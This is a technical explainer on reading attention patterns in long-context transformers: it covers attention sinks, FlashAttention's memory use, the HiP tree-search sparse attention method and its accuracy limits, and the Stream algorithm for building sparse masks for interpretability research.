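# Sub-quadratic sparse attention masks for interpreting long-context transformers

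## Attention patterns and the cost of reading them over long texts

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the earlier tokens, and the table of all these weights is the head's attention pattern. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, use attention patterns as evidence because they show where in the text a head gets its information.

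Each head's attention table has a row and a column for every token, so it grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a million entries per head, which any laptop can hold. A text of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion. A sparse mask is a table of ones and zeros that marks which entries to keep, and a sub-quadratic method tries to find a good mask using computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Engineers devised most such methods to make models run faster. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) adapts one of them to interpretability. How far to trust a mask depends on how much of the full attention pattern it leaves out.

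### One attention head

Every token reaches the head as a list of numbers, and the head multiplies that list by three learned matrices to get three vectors. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what other tokens match against, and the value for what the token passes on. The attention score of a pair is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key. The head divides each score by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a query, which keeps the scores in a workable range and does not change their order. Softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights: it raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for token *i* is the average of the values under those weights:

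$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}p_{ij}\,v_j$$

The sums stop at *i* because of the causal mask. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the calculation at each position cannot use later tokens, and half of the table stays empty.

Take the text "The cat was asleep" and an invented head. Suppose the query of "asleep" has scaled scores of 1, 3, 0 and 0 against the four keys. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.80, and division by that total gives weights of 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.04. If "was" scores 2, 1 and 0 against the first three tokens and "cat" scores 2 and 0 against the first two, the whole pattern looks like this, with queries as rows and keys as columns:

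| | The | cat | was | asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.88 | 0.12 | | |
| **was** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| **asleep** | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the values are (0, 0) for "The", (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for both "was" and "asleep", the output at "asleep" is (0.81, 0.08), which comes mostly from the value at "cat". This is dense attention because the head compares every query with every earlier key.

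### What researchers read from a pattern

From the last row, a reader would guess that the head links "asleep" to the thing that sleeps. Researchers interpret heads in real models in much the same way. One well-known example is the induction head. When a token occurs for the second time, this head puts its weight on whatever followed the token the first time, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. In longer texts, Rosser and colleagues look for heads whose weight concentrates on a few passages, and for the route by which a fact inserted early in the text reaches the answer.

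Attention patterns are weaker evidence of how a model works than they appear to be. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, warns that attention weights alone have repeatedly failed to identify the algorithm a model runs. The weights give the share that each token contributes to an average, but not what the value vectors contain or what later layers do with the result. To find out whether a link matters, a researcher needs to intervene by changing or removing part of the computation and checking whether the output changes.

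The first column of the table shows another difficulty. "Cat" and "was" both put most of their weight on "The", which carries little information. Real models do this on a large scale. Researchers use the term attention sinks for tokens, usually the first or a few early ones, that draw heavy weight from almost every query regardless of content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. The survey also gives a formal test, which counts a token as a sink if its column total in the attention pattern exceeds the average column total by some large factor, for example 1,000. Every row sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1. With a factor of 1,000, no text shorter than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink, and in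 a text of 100,000 tokens a sink must receive, on average, more than one percent of each query's weight.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a query's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus has to go somewhere. The causal mask makes the first token a natural place for it. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can draw on the first one, while the first token has nothing earlier to draw on, so attention never changes its representation. Two training experiments fit this account. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) compared two 160-million-parameter models, one of which was trained with a dedicated extra token at the start of every sample. In that model, the heads concentrated their surplus on the extra token across layers. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) put a fixed,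 meaningless token at different positions during training. Near the start of the text, this token replaced the first token as the sink, but from about the sixteenth position onwards the first token was the sink again, so the role depends on position and hardly on meaning.

Giving surplus attention weight another target has not eliminated its concentration on the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learnable sink parameter, which absorbed the weight in some heads but left the first token dominant in others, and the final recipe omits the parameter. Anyone who reads attention patterns, dense or sparse, therefore has to expect a bright first column that carries almost no information about the text.

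### Time, working memory and storage

Computing attention takes time and working memory, and saving the attention pattern afterwards takes storage. These three requirements can grow at different rates as the text gets longer, though people speak of attention's quadratic cost as a single quantity.

The time needed to compute an attention pattern depends on the number of query-key pairs. At 100,000 tokens, the causal mask leaves about five billion pairs per head, each of which needs a dot product over *d* entries, and a text twice as long has about four times as many. These counts apply to prefill, the single pass in which a model processes the text it has received. In decode, the model generates tokens one at a time, so each step has only one new query. In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the computation per step as linear in the length so far. A researcher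 who needs only one row of the pattern, such as that of the last token before an answer, can therefore compute it from the stored keys in far less time than the whole pattern would take.

The working memory attention needs also used to grow with the square of the text's length. A standard implementation computes the table of scores, writes it to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the table of weights, and reads that back to average the values. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to avoid storing either table in full. The program loads small blocks of keys and values into the processor's fast on-chip memory. For each query, it keeps a running record of the largest score so far, the sum of exponentials measured relative to that score, and the weighted sum of values. When a block contains a larger score, the program scales down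 the earlier sums to match.

The row for "asleep" shows that this works, using one key per block. After "The", the largest score is 1, the sum is 1 and the weighted values are (0, 0). "Cat" has a score of 3, so the old sum is multiplied by $e^{1-3}$, or 0.135, and "cat" adds 1, making the sum 1.135 and the weighted values (1, 0). "Was" and "asleep" each add $e^{0-3}$, about 0.050, to the sum and to the second coordinate of the weighted values. At the end, the sum is 1.235 and the weighted values are (1, 0.100). Dividing the weighted values by the sum gives (0.81, 0.08), exactly the dense output, without ever storing all four weights at once.

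Dao and colleagues prove that FlashAttention returns the exact result, that the memory it needs beyond its inputs and output grows linearly with the text's length, and that the number of operations still grows quadratically. In their test on GPT-2 medium with texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did more arithmetic than the standard program (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) but finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, because it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3.

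Later versions run the same computation faster, but it still grows with the square of the text's length. Zadouri and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, report reaching up to 71 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, which leaves at most a factor of about 1.4 for further tuning on the same hardware. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, have since improved on FlashAttention-4's speed by an average of 7.3 percent across its own set of 24 test cases. A 1.4-fold speedup allows a text about 1.2 times as long to be processed in the same time.

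FlashAttention is a problem for interpretability because it doesn't save the attention pattern. It computes the weights in blocks on the chip and soon overwrites each block. A researcher who wants the full pattern has to write it out, which takes storage that grows with the square of the text's length.

### How much storage

An attention pattern over 100,000 tokens has 100,000 × 100,000 entries, or ten billion. Each entry takes two bytes in a 16-bit number format, so one head's pattern takes 20 gigabytes. Rosser and colleagues use the same figure, and they put the storage for all patterns in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind with 34 layers of 8 heads, at 3.84 terabytes. But 34 layers of 8 heads make 272 heads, which at 20 gigabytes each need 5.44 terabytes. The 3.84 terabyte figure would be correct for 192 heads.

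Both totals also assume that every head can attend to the whole text, but most heads in Gemma 3 cannot. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes five local layers for every global one. Heads in local layers reach back only 1,024 tokens, while those in global layers cover the full context. The published configuration of the 4B version has 29 local layers and 5 global ones (layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30). A local head's pattern therefore has at most 1,024 entries per row, which takes 0.2 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the storage for the full square. The causal mask leaves half of each global pattern empty, so storing only the other half halves its size too.

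| What one stores for Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All heads as full squares | 272 × 20 GB | 5.44 TB |
| All heads, lower half only | 272 × 10 GB | 2.72 TB |
| Actual layout, global heads as full squares | 40 × 20 GB + 232 × 0.2 GB | 0.85 TB |
| Actual layout, global heads lower half only | 40 × 10 GB + 232 × 0.2 GB | 0.45 TB |

So the published figure is too low for the model as *Stream* describes it and about eight times too high for the model as Google built it. The argument still holds, because 450 gigabytes is several times what one graphics processor holds. The model's weights take up only 8 gigabytes in the same number format, less than the lower half of a single global head's pattern. Gemma's 8 heads per layer share 4 sets of keys and values, which reduces the memory needed for keys and values but not for patterns, because each head has its own queries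 and therefore its own pattern.

A program could reduce storage without a sparse mask by computing each pattern piece by piece, as FlashAttention does, and saving only a summary. Averaging over blocks of 32 consecutive tokens makes each table 1,024 times smaller, which reduces a full square from 20 gigabytes to about 20 megabytes. This may well be good enough for a single text, but it still takes quadratic time and blurs the individual links. For example, if a query gives one key a weight of 0.5 in an otherwise empty block, the average for that query is under 0.02. A mask that picks out links without computing every score would avoid the quadratic time, and it could record the links individually if its blocks were small enough.

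### What a mask keeps

Top-k and top-p selection are two rules for choosing which keys a mask keeps. Top-k selection keeps the *k* highest-scoring keys for each query. Top-p selection keeps the smallest set of keys whose weights sum to at least *p*. A mask's retained mass is the share of a query's dense attention weight that falls on the kept keys. In the four-token pattern, top-k selection with *k* = 1 retains 0.81 for "asleep" but only 0.67 for "was". Top-p selection with *p* = 0.9 keeps two keys for each of these queries.

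Top-k selection fixes the size of the mask in advance. Keeping 1,000 keys per query at 100,000 tokens gives 100 million entries, or one percent of the full attention matrix. However, it discards more of the attention weight in heads that spread it widely than in heads that concentrate it. Top-p selection instead keeps enough keys to cover a set share of the weight, such as 95 percent. As Nawrot and colleagues note of such methods, this lets spread-out heads keep more keys, but the amount of computation isn't known beforehand. Top-p is also harder to carry out. Ranking keys requires only their scores, but calculating their weights requires a sum over all keys, so even after finding the best keys one has to estimate the total for the rest. Applying either rule exactly in prefill requires computing every score, which is the computation the mask is meant to avoid.

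The number of keys top-p selection needs depends on how spread out the scores are. In *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealised head whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For such a head, top-p selection needs a constant share of the keys, whatever the length of the text. To retain 95 percent of the weight, their formula gives 74 percent of the keys when σ is 1 and 9 percent when σ is 3. If real heads behaved this way, the size of an exact top-p mask would grow quadratically with text length. Real heads do not quite fit this model. The paper reports that scores in attention maps from BERT, an older language model, have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the mask's growth in long texts has to be measured.

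Whatever the rule, the damage to the head's output has a simple limit. Suppose a mask drops keys that hold a share δ of one query's weight, so that the retained mass is 1 − δ. The head divides the remaining weights by 1 − δ to make them sum to 1 again. Write *o* for the dense output and *ô* for the masked one, and let no value vector be longer than *R*. Then

$$o-\hat o=\sum_{\text{dropped}}p_jv_j+\sum_{\text{kept}}\Big(p_j-\frac{p_j}{1-\delta}\Big)v_j=\sum_{\text{dropped}}p_jv_j-\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{\text{kept}}p_jv_j$$

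In the first term on the right, the weights sum to δ, so its length is at most δ*R*. In the second, the kept weights sum to 1 − δ, which cancels the denominator and leaves at most δ*R* again. Together,

$$\|o-\hat o\|\le 2\delta R$$

Tzachristas and colleagues prove this for top-k selection, but their proof doesn't depend on how the mask chose its keys, so the limit also holds for a mask made of blocks or one that chooses keys badly. They also show that the exact error is δ times the distance between the average dropped value and the average kept value. The error reaches the limit of 2δ*R* when those two averages point in opposite directions and each has the maximum length, *R*.

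If the mask for "asleep" keeps "The" and "cat" and drops the other two, the dropped share δ is 0.08, and *R* is 1. The kept weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the output moves from (0.81, 0.08) to (0.88, 0), a distance of 0.11, which is within the limit of 0.16. In a long text, individually negligible weights can add up in the dropped share. If a mask keeps 1,000 keys out of 100,000 and they hold 90 percent of the weight, each of the other 99,000 keys has on average about a millionth of the weight, but dropping them all may move the output by as much as 0.2*R*.

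The bound applies to one query in one head, and errors from many heads pass through later layers, so a small δ does not by itself guarantee that the model's next token stays the same. Attention sinks can also make a high retained mass misleading. *Attention Needs to Focus* finds that the value vectors of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens. In an extreme case, a sink could hold 80 percent of a query's weight and have a value vector of zero. A mask that keeps only this sink would retain 80 percent of the mass and satisfy the bound, but lose everything the head passed on. Dropping only the sink would preserve all the content, but renormalising the remaining 20 percent of the weight would make the output vector five times too long.

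## Finding the highest-scoring keys by tree search (HiP attention)

Hierarchically Pruned attention, or HiP, searches for a query's top-k keys without computing every score. It scores a few keys spread across the text, then searches more finely around the high-scoring ones. Lee, Park and colleagues designed it to speed up existing language models on long texts without retraining them (*A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention*, 2025). *Stream* adapts HiP to interpretability, where a missed key is left out of the record of what a head attended to.

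### The search for one query

HiP searches for the *k* highest-scoring keys among a query's *T* keys. It first divides the keys, in text order, into *k* chunks of equal length. It then halves each chunk, giving 2*k* pieces, and uses the middle key of each piece as its representative. It scores the query against these representatives and keeps the *k* pieces whose representatives score highest. It repeats the halving and selection on the kept pieces until each piece is a single key. These *k* keys form the query's row in the sparse mask, and softmax runs over their scores alone.

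Take a query with 16 keys and these invented scores:

| Key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With *k* = 2, the search starts from chunks 1–8 and 9–16. When a piece has an even number of keys, this example uses the earlier of its two middle keys.

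| Round | Pieces, with the representative's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 (key 2: 1), 5–8 (key 6: 4), 9–12 (key 10: 1), 13–16 (key 14: 3) | 5–8 and 13–16 |
| 2 | 5–6 (key 5: 3), 7–8 (key 7: 6), 13–14 (key 13: 2), 15–16 (key 15: 1) | 5–6 and 7–8 |
| 3 | key 5: 3, key 6: 4, key 7: 6, key 8: 5 | 7 and 8 |

Keys 7 and 8 are the true top two and receive 81 percent of the query's dense attention weight. The search works here because the scores rise gradually towards key 7, so key 6's score is a good indication of its neighbours' scores.

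If the score of key 12 rises from 1 to 8 and the other scores stay the same, key 12 should get 82 percent of the weight. But key 10 represents the piece 9–12 and still scores 1, so HiP drops that piece in the first round. The search again ends with keys 7 and 8, which now hold only 15 percent of the weight. HiP never computes the score of key 12, so it gets the same twelve numbers in both cases, and you can't tell from its output that the second mask is bad. Any method that never reads some of the keys can fail in this way.

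### The number of dot products

A chunk starts with *T*/*k* keys and shrinks by half each round, so the search takes log₂(*T*/*k*) rounds. Each round takes 2*k* dot products, which makes the cost per query

$$2k\,\log_2\frac{T}{k}$$

For *k* = 512, the counts for the last token of a text are:

| Keys | Rounds | Dot products in HiP | Dot products in dense attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 7 | 7,168 | 65,536 |
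| 1,048,576 | 11 | 11,264 | 1,048,576 |

A text 16 times as long needs four more rounds. For a fixed *k*, the total work over all *T* queries grows as *T* log *T*. (Lee and colleagues count log₂ *T* rounds, which gives the same rate of growth.) Earlier tokens have fewer keys to search, and the causal mask halves the total for dense attention, so HiP reduces the work about fivefold over a whole text of 65,536 tokens, compared with ninefold for the last token.

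Compute grows near-linearly with context length only if *k* stays fixed. A *k* of 512 is 0.8 percent of 65,536 keys but only 0.05 percent of 1,048,576. If a head needs a constant share of the keys, *k* must grow with context length, and compute would be quadratic again.

### Why the search works on blocks

The number of dot products does not predict running time very well. Graphics processors have units that multiply small matrices of a fixed size in a few clock cycles. Dense attention suits these units because it compares many queries with the same keys. HiP searches the tree separately for each query and compares each one with different keys, so there is no shared matrix to multiply.

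HiP therefore runs one search for each block of neighbouring queries and treats short runs of keys as single units. The score of a piece is the highest score between any query in the block and any key in the piece's representative run. Every query in the block gets the same row of the mask. An earlier version of the method, described in *HiP Attention* (Lee, Park et al., 2024), used blocks of 32 queries and runs of 2 keys by default.

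The same 2024 paper measures how much time is saved when queries share a search. On Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with 12,000 tokens of context and 32 queries at a time, HiP took 85.3 milliseconds when each query had its own search and 3.5 milliseconds when all 32 shared one. FlashAttention-2, which computes every score, took 20.3 milliseconds. Without sharing, HiP therefore took about four times as long as exact attention, despite computing far fewer dot products. Sharing did not hurt the model's predictions in the same setting. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), was 5.60 with separate searches and 5.59 with shared ones.

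Blocks also make the mask small. For 100,000 tokens and *k* = 512, the mask lists 256 key blocks for each of 3,125 query blocks, or 800,000 indices in total. At four bytes each, they take 3.2 megabytes per head, compared with 20 gigabytes for the full attention pattern. But if one query in a block of 32 has a strong match, the mask keeps that match for all 32, so the mask alone isn't enough to tell which tokens used it. A researcher can find out by computing the exact scores of the kept pairs, which takes little compute because there are only 512 per query.

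Some entries in the mask do not come from the search. In the 2024 experiments, every query also kept a window of 128 recent keys and 32 keys at the start of the text, where the attention sinks are. So every head's mask has a full first column and a full diagonal band, regardless of what the head does.

### Attention locality

HiP relies on neighbouring keys having similar scores, a property that Lee and colleagues call attention locality. They assume that, for a given query, the difference between the scores of two keys Δ tokens apart follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(Δ) that increases with Δ.

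The main evidence comes from the second head in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its score differences were close to normally distributed, with a mean near zero and a standard deviation, σ, that grew with distance. An appendix extends the measurements to more heads and layers and to two other models, Qwen2 7B and Exaone 3.0 7.8B. The normal curve fitted well in nearly every case, and the exceptions were a few heads in Qwen2's first layer. σ grew roughly as the logarithm of the distance. The mean drifted away from zero at longer distances, in a direction that varied between heads, but its magnitude stayed well below σ.

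These measurements support locality as an average over many pairs of keys. They are much weaker evidence about the pairs that decide whether the search succeeds, those between a query's best key and the keys around it. If one key in a long text scores far above its neighbours, it adds only a handful of pairs to a distribution of thousands and barely changes it. A head can therefore pass the test for locality and still have an occasional isolated key that HiP misses.

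### What the theorem proves

The abstract says the search is "mathematically guaranteed to have better performance than random attention pruning". The theorem behind this claim covers only a search for the single best key (*k* = 1) and one split of the text into two halves. It shows that the half whose middle key scores higher is more likely to contain the best key, provided that the best key is equally likely to be anywhere, score differences follow the locality assumption, and differences at different distances are independent.

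The proof compares two distances. The best key is *a* tokens from the representative of its own half and *b* tokens from the other representative, and *a* is never larger than *b* if the representatives sit in the middle. The integral that Lee and colleagues give for the probability that the nearer representative scores higher simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}$$

This is 50 percent when the two spreads are equal, 63 percent when σ(*b*) is 1.5 times σ(*a*), and 70 percent when it is double. The 2024 version used the first key of each piece as the representative, so a best key near the end of the first half was closer to the second half's representative than to its own. The 2025 version moved the representative to the middle for this reason.

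Lee and colleagues extend the result from one split to the whole search by arguing informally that repeated splits should also do better than chance. That is plausible, but a search can beat chance and still miss the best key for almost every query. With *k* = 1 and 65,536 keys, the search has to make 16 splits. If each split were right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the search would find the best key for 0.3 percent of queries, about 200 times the 0.0015 percent expected from random guessing.

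In practice HiP keeps hundreds of pieces per round, which makes it much less likely to discard the best key, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. With *k* = 512, a representative has to rank in the top half of 1,024 representatives from all over the text, so comparing it with one neighbour is a poor guide to whether it will be kept. If the keys around an isolated best key have ordinary scores, their piece has about an even chance of surviving the first round, and it must then survive several more.

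Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption also fails. In layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, they took the score difference between one key and a second, and between the same key and a third. The correlation between these differences was about 0.4 when the second and third keys were far apart and about 0.7 when they were close together. Lee and colleagues argue that independence is a fair approximation in the early rounds, when representatives are far apart, but not in the last few.

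### How many of the right keys it finds

Lee and colleagues observed this problem in the last few rounds of the search, when its choices became nearly random. By then the remaining pieces were so close together that their representatives had similar scores. This does harm when neighbouring scores differ, because a key that scores 2 points above its neighbour gets 7.4 times the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested keeping all the keys in a range of 16 or 32 tokens around each block that the search selected. On LongBench, a set of question-answering and summarising tasks over long texts, this raised HiP's score with *k* = 512 from 92.4 percent of the dense model's score to 97.5 and 97.9 percent. It also raised the prefill time at 128,000 tokens from 106 milliseconds to 181 and 227, compared with 855 for FlashAttention, and they left the change out of the final method. Part of the gain may come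 from keeping more keys, but the result still suggests that HiP is better at finding the right passage than the right token within it. A mask should therefore be easier to trust at a resolution of 16 or 32 tokens than at the level of single words.

Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence of how many true top-k keys the search finds. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by running the search several times on Llama 2 7B, randomly shifting the splitting points slightly each time, and keeping every key that any run selected. In the 2024 version, they report that the combined masks were 1.26 to 1.49 times the size of a single run's mask. There is only one true top-k set, apart from ties, so at least some of the runs had selected wrong keys. The combined masks filled gaps that the single search had left in vertical, diagonal and evenly spaced patterns. They also gave better perplexity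 than a single search that kept equally many keys, so the recovered keys were useful to the model.

### Why the early layers stay dense

HiP leaves the original attention in place in the first few layers, where heads tend to spread their weight almost evenly over the text. Top-k selection handles this case worst. If a head gave 32,000 keys equal weight, any mask with 512 keys would retain only 1.6 percent of the total weight.

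The 2024 paper tested how many layers to leave dense by measuring the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each additional dense layer tended to lower perplexity, and the third lowered it most, so the default became three dense layers for the 7B model and four for the 13B. The combined masks from randomised splits gave slightly lower perplexity than this default even with no dense layers, but they required several searches per query.

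Keeping three layers dense makes the whole model's attention time quadratic again, with a smaller constant. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so even if attention in the other 29 took no time, total attention time would fall by a factor of at most 10.7. Keeping the first three layers dense also leaves them without a sparse mask to interpret, and these are the layers whose attention patterns a small mask would describe worst.

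### Accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B

Lee and colleagues tested the 2025 version mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens. On PG19, a collection of books, perplexity rose from 8.12 with dense attention to 8.65 with HiP, so the model assigned about 6 percent less probability to the correct next token on average. HiP computed attention 9 times faster in prefill and 30 times faster in decode.

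For the other tests, they applied HiP to prefill only, to decode only, or to both. This separation is useful for interpretability, because a researcher who studies how a model reads a given text needs masks for prefill. On LongBench, where texts reach 32,000 tokens, HiP kept these shares of the dense model's score:

| Stage that uses HiP | *k* = 512 | *k* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode only | 96% | 98% |
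| Prefill only | 99% | 101% |
| Both | 93% | 98% |

When both stages were sparse, StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, reached 36 percent, and masks made of vertical and diagonal lines reached 69 to 74 percent. Training the model a little further with HiP in place brought it back to 100 percent. That training changed the weights, so masks from the retrained model describe a model slightly different from the original.

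Matching the dense model's score is good evidence for a mask only if the task needs distant parts of the text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the dense model scored 63.2 percent, HiP 63.1 and StreamingLLM 63.2, although StreamingLLM cannot read most of a long prompt. Lee and colleagues say this is probably because the answer depends only on the question at the end of the prompt.

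RULER is more demanding. Its tasks include finding several planted facts and tracking how variables change in the course of a long text. HiP with *k* = 2,048 got these scores, in percent:

| Tokens | Dense | HiP in decode only | HiP in prefill only | HiP in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 95.5 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| 8k | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| 16k | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 90.0 |
| 32k | 87.4 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
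| 64k | 84.7 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| 128k | 77.0 | 38.9 | 52.0 | 21.1 |

HiP is practically as good as dense attention up to 16,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, using HiP only for prefill lowers the score by 25 points, and using it for both prefill and decoding lowers it by 56. The masks at that length must omit links the model needs. They keep 1.6 percent of the keys for the last token, compared with 12.5 percent at 16,000 tokens.

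Lee and colleagues claim that HiP preserves the model's effective context length, the longest text it can still use well. They list 32,000 tokens for dense attention and for HiP in only prefill or only decode, but 16,000 for HiP in both, so the claim fails for the fully sparse model. Their scores suggest a larger loss. By the 80 percent threshold they use to highlight scores, the dense model reaches 64,000 tokens, HiP in one stage 32,000 and HiP in both 16,000. With a threshold of 85 percent, dense attention and HiP in prefill alone would both reach 32,000 tokens, but HiP in decode alone would reach only 16,000.

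In a simpler test, the model has to find a five-digit passkey in repeated filler text, which is close to the isolated key in the worked example. With HiP in prefill only and *k* = 1,024, accuracy was 100 percent at 32,000 tokens, 77 percent at 64,000 and 28 percent at 128,000. Adding vertical and diagonal lines to the mask raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens to 93 percent. Dense attention scored 100 percent at every length. The search seems to have often missed the passkey, and the extra lines seem to have restored it to the mask. A researcher tracing how a model retrieves one planted fact is likely to see the same kind of miss in long texts.

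The decode results also depend on how often HiP repeats the search, because it can reuse a mask for several new tokens. With a fresh search for every token, decoding at 128,000 tokens was 6.8 times faster overall than with FlashAttention, and the LongBench score was 96.0 percent of the score with dense attention. With one search for every eight tokens, decoding was 14.3 times faster and the LongBench score fell to 92.4 percent of the dense score. Both speeds come from a version with no dense layers. When HiP searches only once every eight tokens, seven of the eight use a mask computed for an earlier token, so the mask is a poor record of what each new token attended to.

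### InfiniteHiP

HiP needs only a small part of the stored keys at any moment, so the rest can stay in the computer's main memory. Lee and colleagues used this to increase the maximum context of an 8B model on a 24-gigabyte gaming card from 16,000 tokens to 64,000. At that length, their program generated 95 tokens per second, compared with 2 for FlashAttention with all keys in main memory.

HiP's successor, *InfiniteHiP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), extends the same idea to 3 million tokens on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. It also adjusts how the model encodes token positions, so that the model can handle texts longer than those in its training. For a text of 1 million tokens, *InfiniteHiP* reports 18.95 times faster attention during decoding, again without retraining. The method never permanently removes anything from memory, so a key that the search drops for one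 query remains available to the next. But capacity and speed are weak evidence that the search finds the right keys at such lengths. In the original HiP search with *k* = 512, each representative in the first round would have to stand for about 2,900 tokens of a 3-million-token text.

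## Stream, sparse masks made for interpretability

Stream produces sparse masks for researchers to study, whereas HiP uses its masks to skip computation and discards each one once the layer has produced its output. Rosser and colleagues released Stream in October 2025 and revised their paper in February 2026. They use the name Sparse Tracing for the general idea of studying a model through the masks of a sparse attention method. Stream is their algorithm for this, and it closely follows HiP. For each block of query tokens in each head, it selects *k* blocks of earlier tokens. It covers all heads in one pass through the model, while many interpretability methods need a new run for every component they examine.

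The working assumption is that the links a sparse method keeps are the ones that produce the model's output. HiP's benchmark scores give this some support, since a model that still answers correctly must have kept enough links. That is sufficient for an engineer, but a researcher also wants to know which of those links affected the output.

### The search, with a causal mask inside it

Stream takes the queries and keys of one head, a causal mask, two block sizes and *k*, and then works as follows:

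1. It pads the text with empty positions until the length is a multiple of both block sizes. With blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens gets 24 empty positions and makes 32 blocks.
2. It shrinks the causal mask to one entry per pair of blocks. The entry is 1 if at least one query in the query block may attend to at least one key in the key block.
3. For each query block, it starts HiP's tree search over the key blocks of the whole text, with 2*k* pieces in the first round.
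4. It gives any piece without a permitted block a score of minus infinity. In every other piece, the first permitted block serves as the representative. As in HiP, the piece's score is the largest dot product between a query in the query block and a key in the representative, but only permitted pairs count.
5. It halves the best *k* pieces and repeats the scoring until each piece is a single block.
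6. It records these blocks as the query block's row in the mask, and leaves a place empty where a piece contains nothing permitted.

Stream adds the padding and the causal mask, neither of which is in the version of HiP that Rosser and colleagues reprint. Without a causal mask, a query near the start of the text could fill its *k* places with later tokens, which it cannot attend to.

A query block with *k* or fewer permitted key blocks keeps all of them, because at most *k* pieces contain any permitted blocks. The first *k* rows of every mask are therefore complete, and each later row keeps a smaller share of its permitted blocks. In a text of 313 blocks with *k* = 5, the fifth row keeps everything and the last row keeps 1.6 percent. Rosser and colleagues list this among Stream's limitations and suggest letting *k* vary.

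Stream builds on the 2024 version of HiP and represents each piece by its first permitted block. Under a causal mask, the permitted blocks are always the earliest ones, so the representative is the first block of the piece. It can be a later block only under other masks, such as the sliding windows of Gemma 3's local layers, where the permitted keys can begin partway through a piece. Stream therefore has the weakness that HiP's designers removed in 2025 by moving the representatives to the middle of each piece.

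The printed listing also has two errors that anyone implementing it has to correct. It numbers the chunks from 1 to *k* but starts chunk *j* at position *jT*/*k*, so a literal implementation skips the beginning of the text, where the attention sinks are. Numbering from 0 fixes this. The second error is that the chunk boundaries are in tokens, while the later steps treat them as block numbers. Both errors were already in the HiP listing.

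The scoring rule has a more serious consequence for the finished mask. A block's score is its single largest dot product, which can be a poor guide to the weight the block receives. Compare a block that has one scaled score of 5 and 31 very low ones with a block whose 32 scores are all 4.5. Stream ranks the block with the 5 higher, but the other gets about 19 times the weight. The rule also compares scores across queries before softmax has put them on a common footing. Take two queries that share a row, and four key blocks of one key each:

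| | Block W | Block X | Block Y | Block Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query A** | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| **Query B** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest score** | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With *k* = 3, the shared row keeps X, Y and Z. It drops W, which had 98 percent of query B's weight, because query A's scores are all higher than query B's. HiP has the same weakness, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but in Stream it removes a head's main link from the record.

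### Block size as resolution

The query and key block sizes set how finely the mask describes the text. Rosser and colleagues suggest 32 tokens for roughly a sentence and 128 for roughly a paragraph. A text of 10,000 tokens makes 313 blocks of 32 or 79 blocks of 128. One mask entry covers 1,024 token pairs at the finer setting and 16,384 at the coarser one, so a reader can learn from it only that something in one block may have drawn on something in another. Block boundaries also fall at fixed positions, so they often split sentences. Rosser and colleagues list aligning blocks with sentences as future work.

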